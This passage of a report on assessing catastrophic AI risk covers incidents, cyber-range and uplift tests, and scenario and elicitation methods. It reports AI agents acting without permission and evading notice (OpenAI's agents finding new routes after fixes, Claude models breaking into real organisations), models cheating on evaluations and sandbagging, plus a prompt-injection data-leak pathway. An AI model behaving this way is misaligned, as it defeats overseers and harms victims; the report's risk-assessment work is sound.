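### How far the precursors reach

None of these events came near a legal threshold for catastrophe. The recorded losses were mainly credentials, data, and time spent cleaning up. To kill many people, an agent would also need a target whose failure is deadly, the ability to disable it, and enough time before somebody intervened. The incidents provide some evidence about how much time an agent might have, since OpenAI took more than a week to notice what its agents were doing and Anthropic took months. There is almost no evidence in them about whether an agent would continue once it was clear that people would die.

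How much an incident changes an estimate therefore depends on how many steps are left. Suppose an assessor had described a catastrophe as four steps, each with a 10% chance given the ones before it, for a total of 1 in 10,000. Because of the 2026 incidents, she raises the chance of the first step, an agent getting out unnoticed, to 50%. The total rises fivefold to 1 in 2,000. Even if she were certain of that step, the total would rise only to 1 in 1,000, because the incidents have not changed her view of the other three.

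She should check that last assumption. OpenAI believes that its monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. A lack of monitoring helps an agent get out and gives it more time to find a dangerous target and disable it. If the same weakness makes several steps more likely, raising only the first step's probability will leave the estimate too low.

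## What do tests of a model show?

In a test, unlike in an incident, assessors choose the conditions, repeat them, and count the failures as well as the successes. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers analyse new models mainly by testing them. But no test produces the full harm it is meant to warn about, so assessors have to argue for what the results show about that harm.

### What each kind of test measures

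The cheapest test to run is a question set, in which a model answers hundreds of written questions and a program marks the answers. The score shows how much the model knows. By December 2025 the most advanced systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

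In a task-based test, the model performs a task and a program checks the result. Many hacking tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

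Such exercises test one skill at a time, while a simulated environment requires the model to combine many skills over a longer task. For hacking, evaluators use a *cyber range*, an imitation computer network in which the model has to get from an initial point of access to a distant target.

Red-teaming tests a model's safeguards, and the result depends on the testers' skill as well as on the model. AISI's red team took minutes to find a general way round the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later one, but the Department reports that every system tested still had some weakness. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get round cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A determined attacker will make more than one request, so the chance that at least one gets through can be well above 8.5%, unless the developer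 closes the account first.

Researchers sometimes train a model to have a flaw, such as hiding an ability, and check whether their methods can find it. AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) this way. If a method misses a planted flaw, nobody should trust it to find one that arose by accident. If it finds the planted flaw, that is good evidence only that it can find similar ones.

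In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of people an AI system and another group only the tools available before it, then compare how many in each group complete a task.

### From a score to a harm

Suppose a model does well on a test of breaking into company networks. It takes four inferences to get from that score to a prediction of disaster.

For a test result to predict harm, the test has to measure the ability in question, and a model can sometimes pass without having it. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that passes by finding the answer file may have little hacking skill. The ability also has to carry over to real conditions, where networks are larger and messier and may be monitored. A criminal with access to the model, or an agent acting without permission, then has to use the ability. Finally, the defences have to fail, including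 the developer's filters and monitoring and the victim's software updates, alarms and backups.

No single kind of test covers all of this. A question set supports at most the first inference. A cyber range imitates some of the real conditions. An uplift trial adds human users, although they are volunteers rather than criminals. Red-teaming tests the developer's own defences. None of these tests shows how many people would attempt the harm.

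A high score on a test of a dangerous capability leaves most of the steps from capability to harm unproven. A low score, if it is correct, rules out harm through that capability. For example, a model that can't hack can't do damage by hacking, whatever its users intend. A low score is therefore a convenient basis for releasing a model, which makes errors that lower scores especially dangerous. They may lead a developer to release a harmful model, whereas errors that raise scores may lead it to restrict a harmless one.

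### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in laboratory biology, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence, without being given protocols or told which materials to use.

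A random draw assigned 77 people to a group with internet access and the leading AI models of the time, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only internet access. The staff who marked the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

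Nine successes among 153 people are too few to show that AI doesn't help. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1. Specialists and experienced forecasters whom they surveyed expected 12% and 27%, a ratio of 2.25. Both ratios lie inside the interval, so the trial didn't rule out the effect it was designed to detect or the one the survey respondents expected.

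Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance, called its *power*, of detecting a real doubling of the odds. A doubling would have meant roughly nine or ten successes in the AI group instead of four.

Because completion rates had proved so low, the researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. In this model, AI makes success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of any improvement is about 86%. (Both intervals happen to end at 2.62, but they come from different calculations.) This estimate deserves less weight than one from a planned analysis. It also applies to a single typical task rather than the whole sequence.

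Some of the other results favour AI too. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. The Department claimed that AI was helping non-experts with laboratory work previously out of their reach, and these findings fit that claim better than the main result does.

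The importance of an effect this size depends on how many people try. Suppose 1,000 novices attempted a task at which 66 would succeed without AI. With AI, the central estimate is about 94 successes, and the interval runs from 49 to 173. If the task were the hardest step in making a dangerous virus, 107 more people able to do it would be a grave change, while 17 fewer would be a small improvement. The trial's results are consistent with both, but they make a tenfold effect unlikely for these tasks, people and models.

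Participants mostly used models that are now old, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and chose the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues point to newer biology tools that make fewer such errors. People are also getting more practice with AI. For both reasons, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high for a novice using a model from late 2026, but the trial can't show by how much.

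The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project. These omissions made the tasks easier than a real attempt for both groups, so their effect on the ratio between the groups is hard to judge. AI might help more with planning and ordering than with handling cells, for which both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

The result for novices is also weak evidence about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. So it doesn't resolve Anthropic's concern that Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers.

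### A simulated attack on a company

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

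A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the two success rates alone don't show that the later version was better. Results on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial systems, are stronger evidence. The first version had failed to complete it, while the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI notes that capability can jump like this between versions of the same model, so developers need to test new versions even when the product name hasn't changed.

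The simulation omits much of what makes a real attack difficult. The model started with access to the network, and AISI's experts had arranged the weaknesses in a sequence, so a route to the target existed. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once somebody had gained access.

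These omissions matter more for some victims than for others. A bank has a security team that may notice the intruder at step five. A small clinic may have nobody watching, so a test without defenders is fairly realistic for the clinic.

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, including automated protection on its machines, and no deliberately placed route to the target. The models had to gain administrative control of the research network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 to do this. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explains that the much-quoted figure of about five hours was its fastest run.

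| Range | Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Number of attempts not given |
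| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login details.

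Zero Energy still lacked human or AI defenders, real users and the cloud services that most organisations depend on. AISI had also switched off one set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is reasonable as a description of the models' ability, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. But the setup error and the missing protections made the network easier to take over, so the result is a minimum only for the range as it ran. The models might do worse on the range AISI meant to build.

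The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's security design, doesn't regard the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, as saying the result also provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own.

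Tests by Irregular, a security company, suggest that the missing defenders matter. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94% on the first and 85% on the second. But Astra scored 52% on evasion, close to Sol's 51%. Irregular judged that Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, so readers need to check which defences each tester means by the word.

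AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. The protection from these safeguards may be temporary, because AISI has found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

### When testers don't try hard enough

A model's score depends partly on how well the testers bring out its abilities. This work is called *capability elicitation*, and it can include improving the instructions, adding tools, or allowing more attempts and computing power. Weak elicitation makes the score too low.

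AISI limits elicitation in its set of narrower hacking tasks by capping each model at 2.5 million tokens per task, so that it can compare models from different years. Under this cap, GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest tasks, but it solved that task on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. On the ranges, AISI allows 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit.

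AISI keeps the small limit because without it models succeed too often for anyone to calculate how long a task they can handle. The test is useful for following a trend, but it deliberately restricts what the model can do. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know its full ability and shouldn't rely on this test to measure it.

Assessors can raise the budget until the score stops improving. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, they should report it as a minimum. They can also turn off refusals, try several sets of tools and train the model further on similar tasks. Ziosi and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can alter results considerably, so testers should try more than one prompt. Assessors also need a safety margin because later users may find better methods than the testers did.

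Uplift trials have the same problem with human participants. Hong and colleagues gave participants four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Someone planning an attack might practise for months. But more use wasn't associated with more success at growing cells, so practice alone might not have changed the result.

### When a model recognises the test

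A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, a problem called *evaluation awareness*. In a test of ability, the main concern is sandbagging, where the model deliberately scores lower than it could. In a test of conduct, the model may follow rules that it would break elsewhere. Both errors make the model look safer than it is.

A test of a model's willingness to attack can also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks nothing is real may attack more readily than it would in ordinary use. The Claude models that broke into real organisations during Anthropic's tests had described those organisations' systems as part of the exercise.

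Testers find it hard to hide what they are doing from an agent. AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment on its research platform and took some precautions, but the agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. This does not show that knowing who is testing it would change the agent's behaviour.

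Testers can remove clues that a task is a test, for example by replacing invented company names and suspiciously tidy files with realistic ones. They can also run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. If a model completed 60 of 100 tasks in the realistic version and 40 in the obvious one, testers would have good reason to suspect sandbagging. Equal scores would be less informative, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

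Testers can read a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though this reasoning may omit things that affect its answer. If they suspect a hidden ability, they can give the model a little extra training on the task. A sudden large improvement suggests that the ability was already there. Models trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, are useful for checking these methods because researchers already know that the models are hiding an ability.

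### When the tests become too easy

A test is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right. It then understates their ability and can no longer show which of them is more capable, just as a school spelling test can't rank professional editors.

AISI's narrower hacking tasks were saturated by May 2026. The longest would take an expert about 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the small token limit. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or part of a faster trend. A saturated test can therefore hide both how capable models are and whether their progress is speeding up.

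A test that is too hard also gives little warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Sol's success rate alone gave no reason to expect this. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

Assessors can reduce this problem by recording partial progress. Before any model had finished "The Last Ones", the average number of steps completed distinguished Opus 4.6 from weaker models. Hong and colleagues also learned more from results on their 22 individual steps than from the few people who completed the whole sequence.

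The other remedy is to build harder tests, but this takes time. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Uplift trials are slow too. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and developers had released newer models by then. A developer with only saturated tests can't use them to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

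AISI plans to better isolate Zero Energy's internal network and to test models starting from outside the network and from inside it. Comparing the results should show how much of the models' success depended on the access they were given by mistake.

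## How are events without precedent worked out in advance?

Before AISI could build Zero Energy, somebody had to decide what kind of attack it should simulate. Tests of dangerous capabilities depend on such scenarios. Some come from incident records, but for the rest, assessors have to invent a sequence of events and then judge whether each step would lead to the next.

### Forward from a capability, backward from a harm

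Suppose several neighbouring electricity companies use AI agents, all built on one model, to plan maintenance. An assessor who works forward starts from something the model can do and keeps asking what could happen next. The model can carry out long planning tasks alone, so one company lets it schedule inspections with little review and asks it to cut costs. Because backup transformers rarely fail, the agent postpones their inspections. A winter storm then damages the main equipment, a backup also fails, and a town loses power for two days. At each step, the assessor also notes what might happen instead, such as an engineer spotting the postponed inspections.

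She works backward from a harm, in this case a region of five million people losing power for two weeks in January, and asks what would have to be true for it to happen. Companies normally restore power much sooner, using spare parts and help from neighbouring companies, so the neighbours must be in trouble too. An enormous storm could cause that. It could also happen if the agents at every company postponed the same inspections, because they share a model and tend to make the same mistakes. An attacker who found one way to mislead the agents could also use it on all the companies at once.

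Working forward from a single company, the assessor foresaw a bad but fairly ordinary power cut. The assessor found the danger of the shared model only by working backward and asking why the usual remedies had failed. But an assessor can work backward only from a harm that somebody has already thought of, whereas working forward can reveal one that nobody had in mind. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing both and using each to check the other.

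### Where the engineers' techniques fail

In a guideword study (HAZOP), the team would apply one word at a time to the agent's inspection orders. "No" means that the agent never orders an inspection. "More" could mean that it orders so many at once that too much equipment is out of service, and "other than" could mean that it sends the crew to the wrong transformer. This works because engineers know what a proper order looks like, but the study can miss a harmful plan made of normal orders. If the agent postpones 30 inspections by two weeks each, every postponement may be acceptable on its own, even though together they leave the region without a reliable backup.

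Failure mode and effects analysis needs a list of parts, and Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI model is hard to divide into parts. Some harms also involve no failure, such as when a model works well and writes excellent malware for a criminal. Wisakanto and colleagues call this a competence-based hazard and expect such hazards to cause larger harms than incompetence does.

A fishbone diagram sorts the possible causes of a failure under headings such as people, equipment and procedures. It is a good way for a group to pool what it knows, but it doesn't show feedback between causes. Suppose engineers trust an AI agent more after each month without a reported mistake, and so check its work less. Its mistakes then go unnoticed for longer, which leads to more months without reported mistakes and more trust. The diagram would list this loop as two unrelated causes, "too little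 checking" and "agent errors".

Fault trees have a different problem with systems that adapt. Once engineers block a route to the unwanted event, they treat that branch as closed, but an agent pursuing a goal may look for another. In July 2026, OpenAI's security team closed the routes it knew its agents were using, and within days the agents found new ones. A fault tree drawn just after the repair would have made the attack on Hugging Face look much less likely than it was. Wisakanto and colleagues write that, to a traditional assessor, modelling an adaptive system is like modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

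Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, considers the traditional techniques suitable for linear pathways, such as a criminal using a model to make a weapon. For pathways with feedback loops and cascading failures, he suggests Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts using STPA draw a diagram of who controls what, then ask how each control action could be unsafe even if every part works as intended, for instance because it comes too late or not at all. In the electricity example, they might discover that the engineer who approves one company's schedule can't see the neighbours' schedules. The diagram contains only the connections the analysts know about. It would not have included the message board of OpenAI's agents, because the agents were supposed to be working separately.

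### A probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for spacecraft, nuclear plants and other systems whose worst failures are rare. They break each possible accident into a sequence of events and estimate how likely and severe it would be. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the method for AI as a spreadsheet. They chose breadth over depth, reasoning that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

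The assessor first records which version of the system she is assessing, what access she has, what safeguards are in place and what period the estimates cover, such as one year or five. She then works through a list of the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories:

- **Capabilities**, such as planning or acting without supervision.
- **Domain knowledge** in high-risk fields, such as biology or cybersecurity.
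- **Affordances**, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act.
- **Impact domains**, the places where harm ends up, from a person's body to an ecosystem.

She imagines each aspect at the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stays the same. With the electricity agent, she might ask what would change if it could operate switches as well as schedule inspections, without being any more intelligent. She looks for harm from the system succeeding at something people don't want, failing at something they do want, or a mixture of the two, such as planning well but overlooking side effects. More thorough assessments also cover pairs of aspects, since an ability that is harmless alone may be dangerous with the right access.

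She then turns each threat into a pathway with six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate them with an attack on an assistant that looks things up in a store of documents:

| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can add outside documents to its store |
| Hazard close to the source | Somebody plants a document containing hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The assistant processes and stores the document |
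| Propagation | It retrieves the document during routine work and follows the instructions |
| Hazard close to the harm | It forwards confidential data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | People's privacy and security |

The least familiar of these is propagation, which is how a risk spreads or grows between steps. The spreadsheet lists ways this can happen. In "accumulation", small harms add up over time. In "correlation", many copies of a system make related decisions, as the electricity agents did. The assessor can apply each entry to an existing pathway and see whether a worse one results.

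Next she assigns each scenario a severity and a likelihood, using broad bands because exact figures would give false precision. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with parallel scales for financial losses, job losses, environmental damage and other harms. An attack that killed 51 people would pass California's threshold for a catastrophe but reach only the second band, which also includes plane crashes. In most likelihood bands, the upper limit is ten times the lower limit.

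The assessor records her judgement in a log, along with the steps of the pathway, her reasons, the quality of the evidence, her assumptions and any likely biases. She also notes how far the result depends on the critical assumptions. For the two-week power cut, she might give a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 over five years, assume that at least three neighbouring companies use the same model, and add that the estimate falls by two bands if only one does. She can also use test results as partial evidence. If red-teamers got past a filter in 30% of attempts, she can use that figure for the step where an attacker does the same, and note how the test differed from real conditions. The log may be the most useful part of the method, because a critic can dispute one assumption without redoing the assessment.

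The spreadsheet converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9 and puts the highest level for each group of aspects on a report card. Teams whose members still disagree after comparing their reasons keep the highest well-justified estimate. These rules are meant to err on the high side for a single scenario, but they can understate the risk from the whole system because a maximum doesn't reflect the number of scenarios. Fifty independent scenarios with a likelihood of 1 in 5,000 each add up to about a 1 in 100 chance that at least one will happen, but the card would show the level for 1 in 5,000. A separate table counts the scenarios in each combination of bands, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

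Each likelihood band comes with everyday examples to help assessors judge small probabilities, but some examples are in the wrong band. The table lists a straight flush in poker (roughly 1 in 70,000) as more likely than four of a kind (roughly 1 in 4,200). It also puts rolling a double six three times in a row (1 in 46,656) between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. These errors are easy to correct, but an assessor who relied on the examples could be off by one or two bands.

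Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that other teams may not reproduce an assessor's results exactly, and that ready-made categories can discourage people from looking beyond them. Expert reviewers liked how the method breaks down scenarios and records uncertainty, which is some evidence that it is usable, but not that its estimates are accurate. The first user tests used an early version of the spreadsheet, and Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to future studies to examine how consistently different assessors use it.

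### Stories for underwriters

A ready-made list of aspects helps an assessor search, but it gives no estimate of the damage a particular disaster would do. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people who write detailed disaster stories should work in turns with insurance underwriters, who estimate losses.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Analysts who study only the first group tend to assume that nothing worse than past events can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Carpenter and colleagues want to imagine events in the third group before those events happen.

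A public or private agency writes a narrative with named actors, actions, places and times. It sends the text to underwriters, who estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. They also revise their estimates for real events as these occur. The agency combines all the estimates, publishes them with the narrative, and then writes a new one. Publishing a narrative about a biological attack would be hard to justify, because one detailed enough for underwriters to price might also help an attacker.

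The mathematical model treats catastrophes as sudden losses that arrive at random. If a type of event happens on average $\lambda$ times a year and costs $\xi$ each time, the expected yearly loss is $\lambda\xi$. An analyst who never speculates may still pick up some of this from casual reading. If she notices a share $\pi$ of it, her estimate falls short by

$$(1-\pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

Suppose underwriters think that an attack costing $100 billion happens once in 200 years. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so an analyst who identifies only 40% of it misses $300 million a year. She also underestimates the range of possible outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues find that speculation helps most in the early rounds if other analysts gradually discover the same dangers on their own.

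The model's weakness is that it measures this shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, because nobody knows the true figure, and assumes that the analyst who doesn't speculate can't have a better estimate. If the true rate is once in 2,000 years, the expected loss is $50 million. The analyst's $200 million is then too high, but much closer than the underwriters' $500 million. The model allows for errors by the underwriters but assumes that these average out to zero. If an alarming story leads all the underwriters to overestimate, more rounds won't correct the average. Carpenter and colleagues discuss such "hyperanxiety" and take seriously the possibility that it could lead a regulator to block useful technology.

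The model also makes the simplifying assumption that one catastrophe doesn't make the next more or less likely. Carpenter and colleagues offer an ingenious defence: a scheming AI system would avoid making its timing predictable. But governments would presumably react to a first catastrophe, which would change the odds of a second. The model also excludes slow harms by design, including a gradual loss of human control over important decisions.

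### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already uses this idea. The government sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack and requires them to estimate what it would cost them. One description gave the location, time and wind for a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and medical claims from workers in the affected area. They could do this without any past case because they knew which buildings and employers they covered there.

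In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (August 2026) proposed that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could produce useful information fairly quickly. Suppose the scenario were an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a large cloud provider for a week. Each insurer would have to find out which of its customers depend on that provider. The government could then combine the answers and might learn that the losses would bankrupt several insurers at once, which no insurer could discover from its own records.

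The comparison with terrorism insurance is much weaker for likelihood. The Atlanta exercise asked mainly for losses, so it doesn't show that underwriters can estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Insurers also know little about harms they don't insure, such as damage to an election or deaths in countries where they sell no policies. Losses caused by an AI agent would also be harder to work out from a fixed description than losses from radioactive dust carried by the wind, because the agent might change its plan after the first day.

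### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published one on AI-enabled terrorism in October 2026. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, explained it in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The pre-mortem starts with an attack that passes the casualty or damage threshold in California's SB 53.

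The attack could be biological, chemical or digital. Casper thinks the attacker will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The attacker would have to trick a closed model into helping, but could use an open-weight model as it is, pay at most a few thousand dollars to train away its refusals, or download a copy that somebody else has already altered. Casper says a search on Hugging Face finds about 15,000 such copies.

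Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks than about hacking, because there is less open research on them and there has been no major incident so far, though he mentions an attack in India in which people had consulted models about toxic substances. The evidence on hacking is stronger. He regards Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as far better than humans at persistent attacks and at finding vulnerabilities. Open-weight models trail by about six months, so he expected one with similar hacking ability by around Christmas 2026. People can check that forecast soon, but not his broader claim that "something's eventually going to happen", because it has no date.

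Developers of closed models can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, and monitor both conversations and users. Casper considers these measures very strong in combination, though not perfect. Few of them work for open-weight models. If he is right, further improvements at the most careful companies will prevent fewer attacks than basic safeguards at the least careful ones.

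Other analysts expect less dramatic changes. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and lists propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. This is compatible with Casper's view, since many groups could use AI for propaganda while one used it for something far worse. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional threats similar weight to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Terrorists have usually preferred cheap and reliable methods, so this seems a fair criticism of scenario work that starts from exotic weapons. Casper notes that companies and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks, so a pre-mortem that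 focuses on the same three may miss the same threats they do.

### Vivid stories, extra details and incomplete lists

People tend to overestimate the likelihood of things they can easily picture, and an attack described with a street corner and a time of day is easier to picture than "a radiological attack on a city". A frightening story can therefore attract money that would do more good against a less vivid danger. Carpenter and colleagues propose keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, and making the stories rich in causes and possible remedies. If a story includes the points at which somebody could have prevented the disaster, the underwriter has reasons to lower her estimate as well as to raise it. These measures probably help, but the underwriter still reads the story, and its vividness could still influence her. An agency could roughly measure that influence by giving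 half the underwriters the full narrative and the other half a plain list of the same steps, then checking whether the first group gave higher probabilities and by how much.

Every added detail also makes a scenario less likely. If the two-week power cut needs five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, its probability is about 3%. If the scenario also specifies that the power fails on a Tuesday, the probability drops to about 0.4%. Readers may still find the longer version more believable, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

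The usual defence is that a detailed story stands for a whole class of similar events. Insurers needed a particular street in Atlanta to calculate losses, but nobody was worried only about that street. This is reasonable, but it creates a problem when the agency adds up its estimates. Suppose it publishes three stories about attacks on power networks that differ only in the city. If underwriters estimate the probability of each exact story, the total will be far too low because it omits every other city. If they estimate the probability of "an attack like this", the agency will count the same danger three times. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that probabilities can be added only if the events do not overlap. Somebody must therefore define the classes before the underwriting starts and tell the underwriters which one each story represents.

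Assessors cannot prove that a list of scenarios is complete. A long list may do harm if it makes people confident that they have thought of everything, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that speculators may underestimate what remains unknown. But assessors can roughly estimate how many scenarios they have missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams work separately, one finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If its 30 scenarios are also half of all scenarios, there are about 60, of which the teams together have found 50. The true number is probably higher, because teams that have read the same papers tend to think of the same things, and some scenarios are harder to think of than others.

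An incomplete list of scenarios can still be useful. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) recalls that the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed a "failure of imagination". A scenario is useful if it leads someone to fix a weakness they would otherwise have left alone. Some of those fixes also protect against dangers that nobody listed. If the electricity companies keep enough engineers who can run the network without the agents, they are better prepared for a bad maintenance plan, a cyberattack, and a failure that no assessor thought of.

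## How far can experts and forecasters be relied on?

Assessors have no past cases from which to estimate the likelihood of a scenario such as the two-week power cut, so they have to ask people who know something about it. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or rankings from specialists. The structure is needed because most predictions people make in ordinary conversation are too vague to check. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the example of a pundit who says that a country may soon face a currency crisis. Since she defines neither "crisis" nor "soon", nobody can show that she was wrong.

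### How structured elicitation works

The organisers first choose whom to ask. For the power cut, a network engineer knows how quickly companies can replace a transformer, and an AI researcher knows whether agents built on one model would make the same mistake, but neither knows both. Some organisers also recruit *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions, who may know little about the subject.

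Who takes part in a survey can determine its result. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 specialists put a risk at 20% and the other 800 put it at 1%, so the median specialist says 1%. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second reply to a survey, the organisers get 100 answers of 20% and 80 of 1%, which gives a median of 20%.

A forecasting question has to specify the event, the deadline and what counts as AI causing it. The question's format also affects the answers, at least from people with little practice at forecasting. In one set of surveys, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one wording and about 1 in 15 million with another. The wordings differed in the example probabilities they showed and in whether people answered in percentages or odds.

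In the *Delphi method*, participants answer on their own and write down their reasons. The organisers show everyone the anonymous answers and reasons, participants may revise their estimates, and the process repeats. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and the written reasons reveal when people disagree only because they read the question differently. But people may move towards the majority just because it is the majority, so a narrower spread of estimates in the last round doesn't prove that the group has learned anything.

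Organisers can also ask *calibration questions*, whose answers they already know or will know soon. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10% of the events to which she gives a 10% chance will happen. Organisers can then give more weight to forecasters who did well on these questions. This is practical for common events, but to check a forecaster's estimates of 0.3%, organisers would need about 1,000 questions given that estimate to expect even three events.

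### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Their mean is 7%, and their median is 1%. A third rule, the *geometric mean of odds*, converts each probability $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiplies the odds, takes the cube root (because there are three experts) and converts the result back to a probability:

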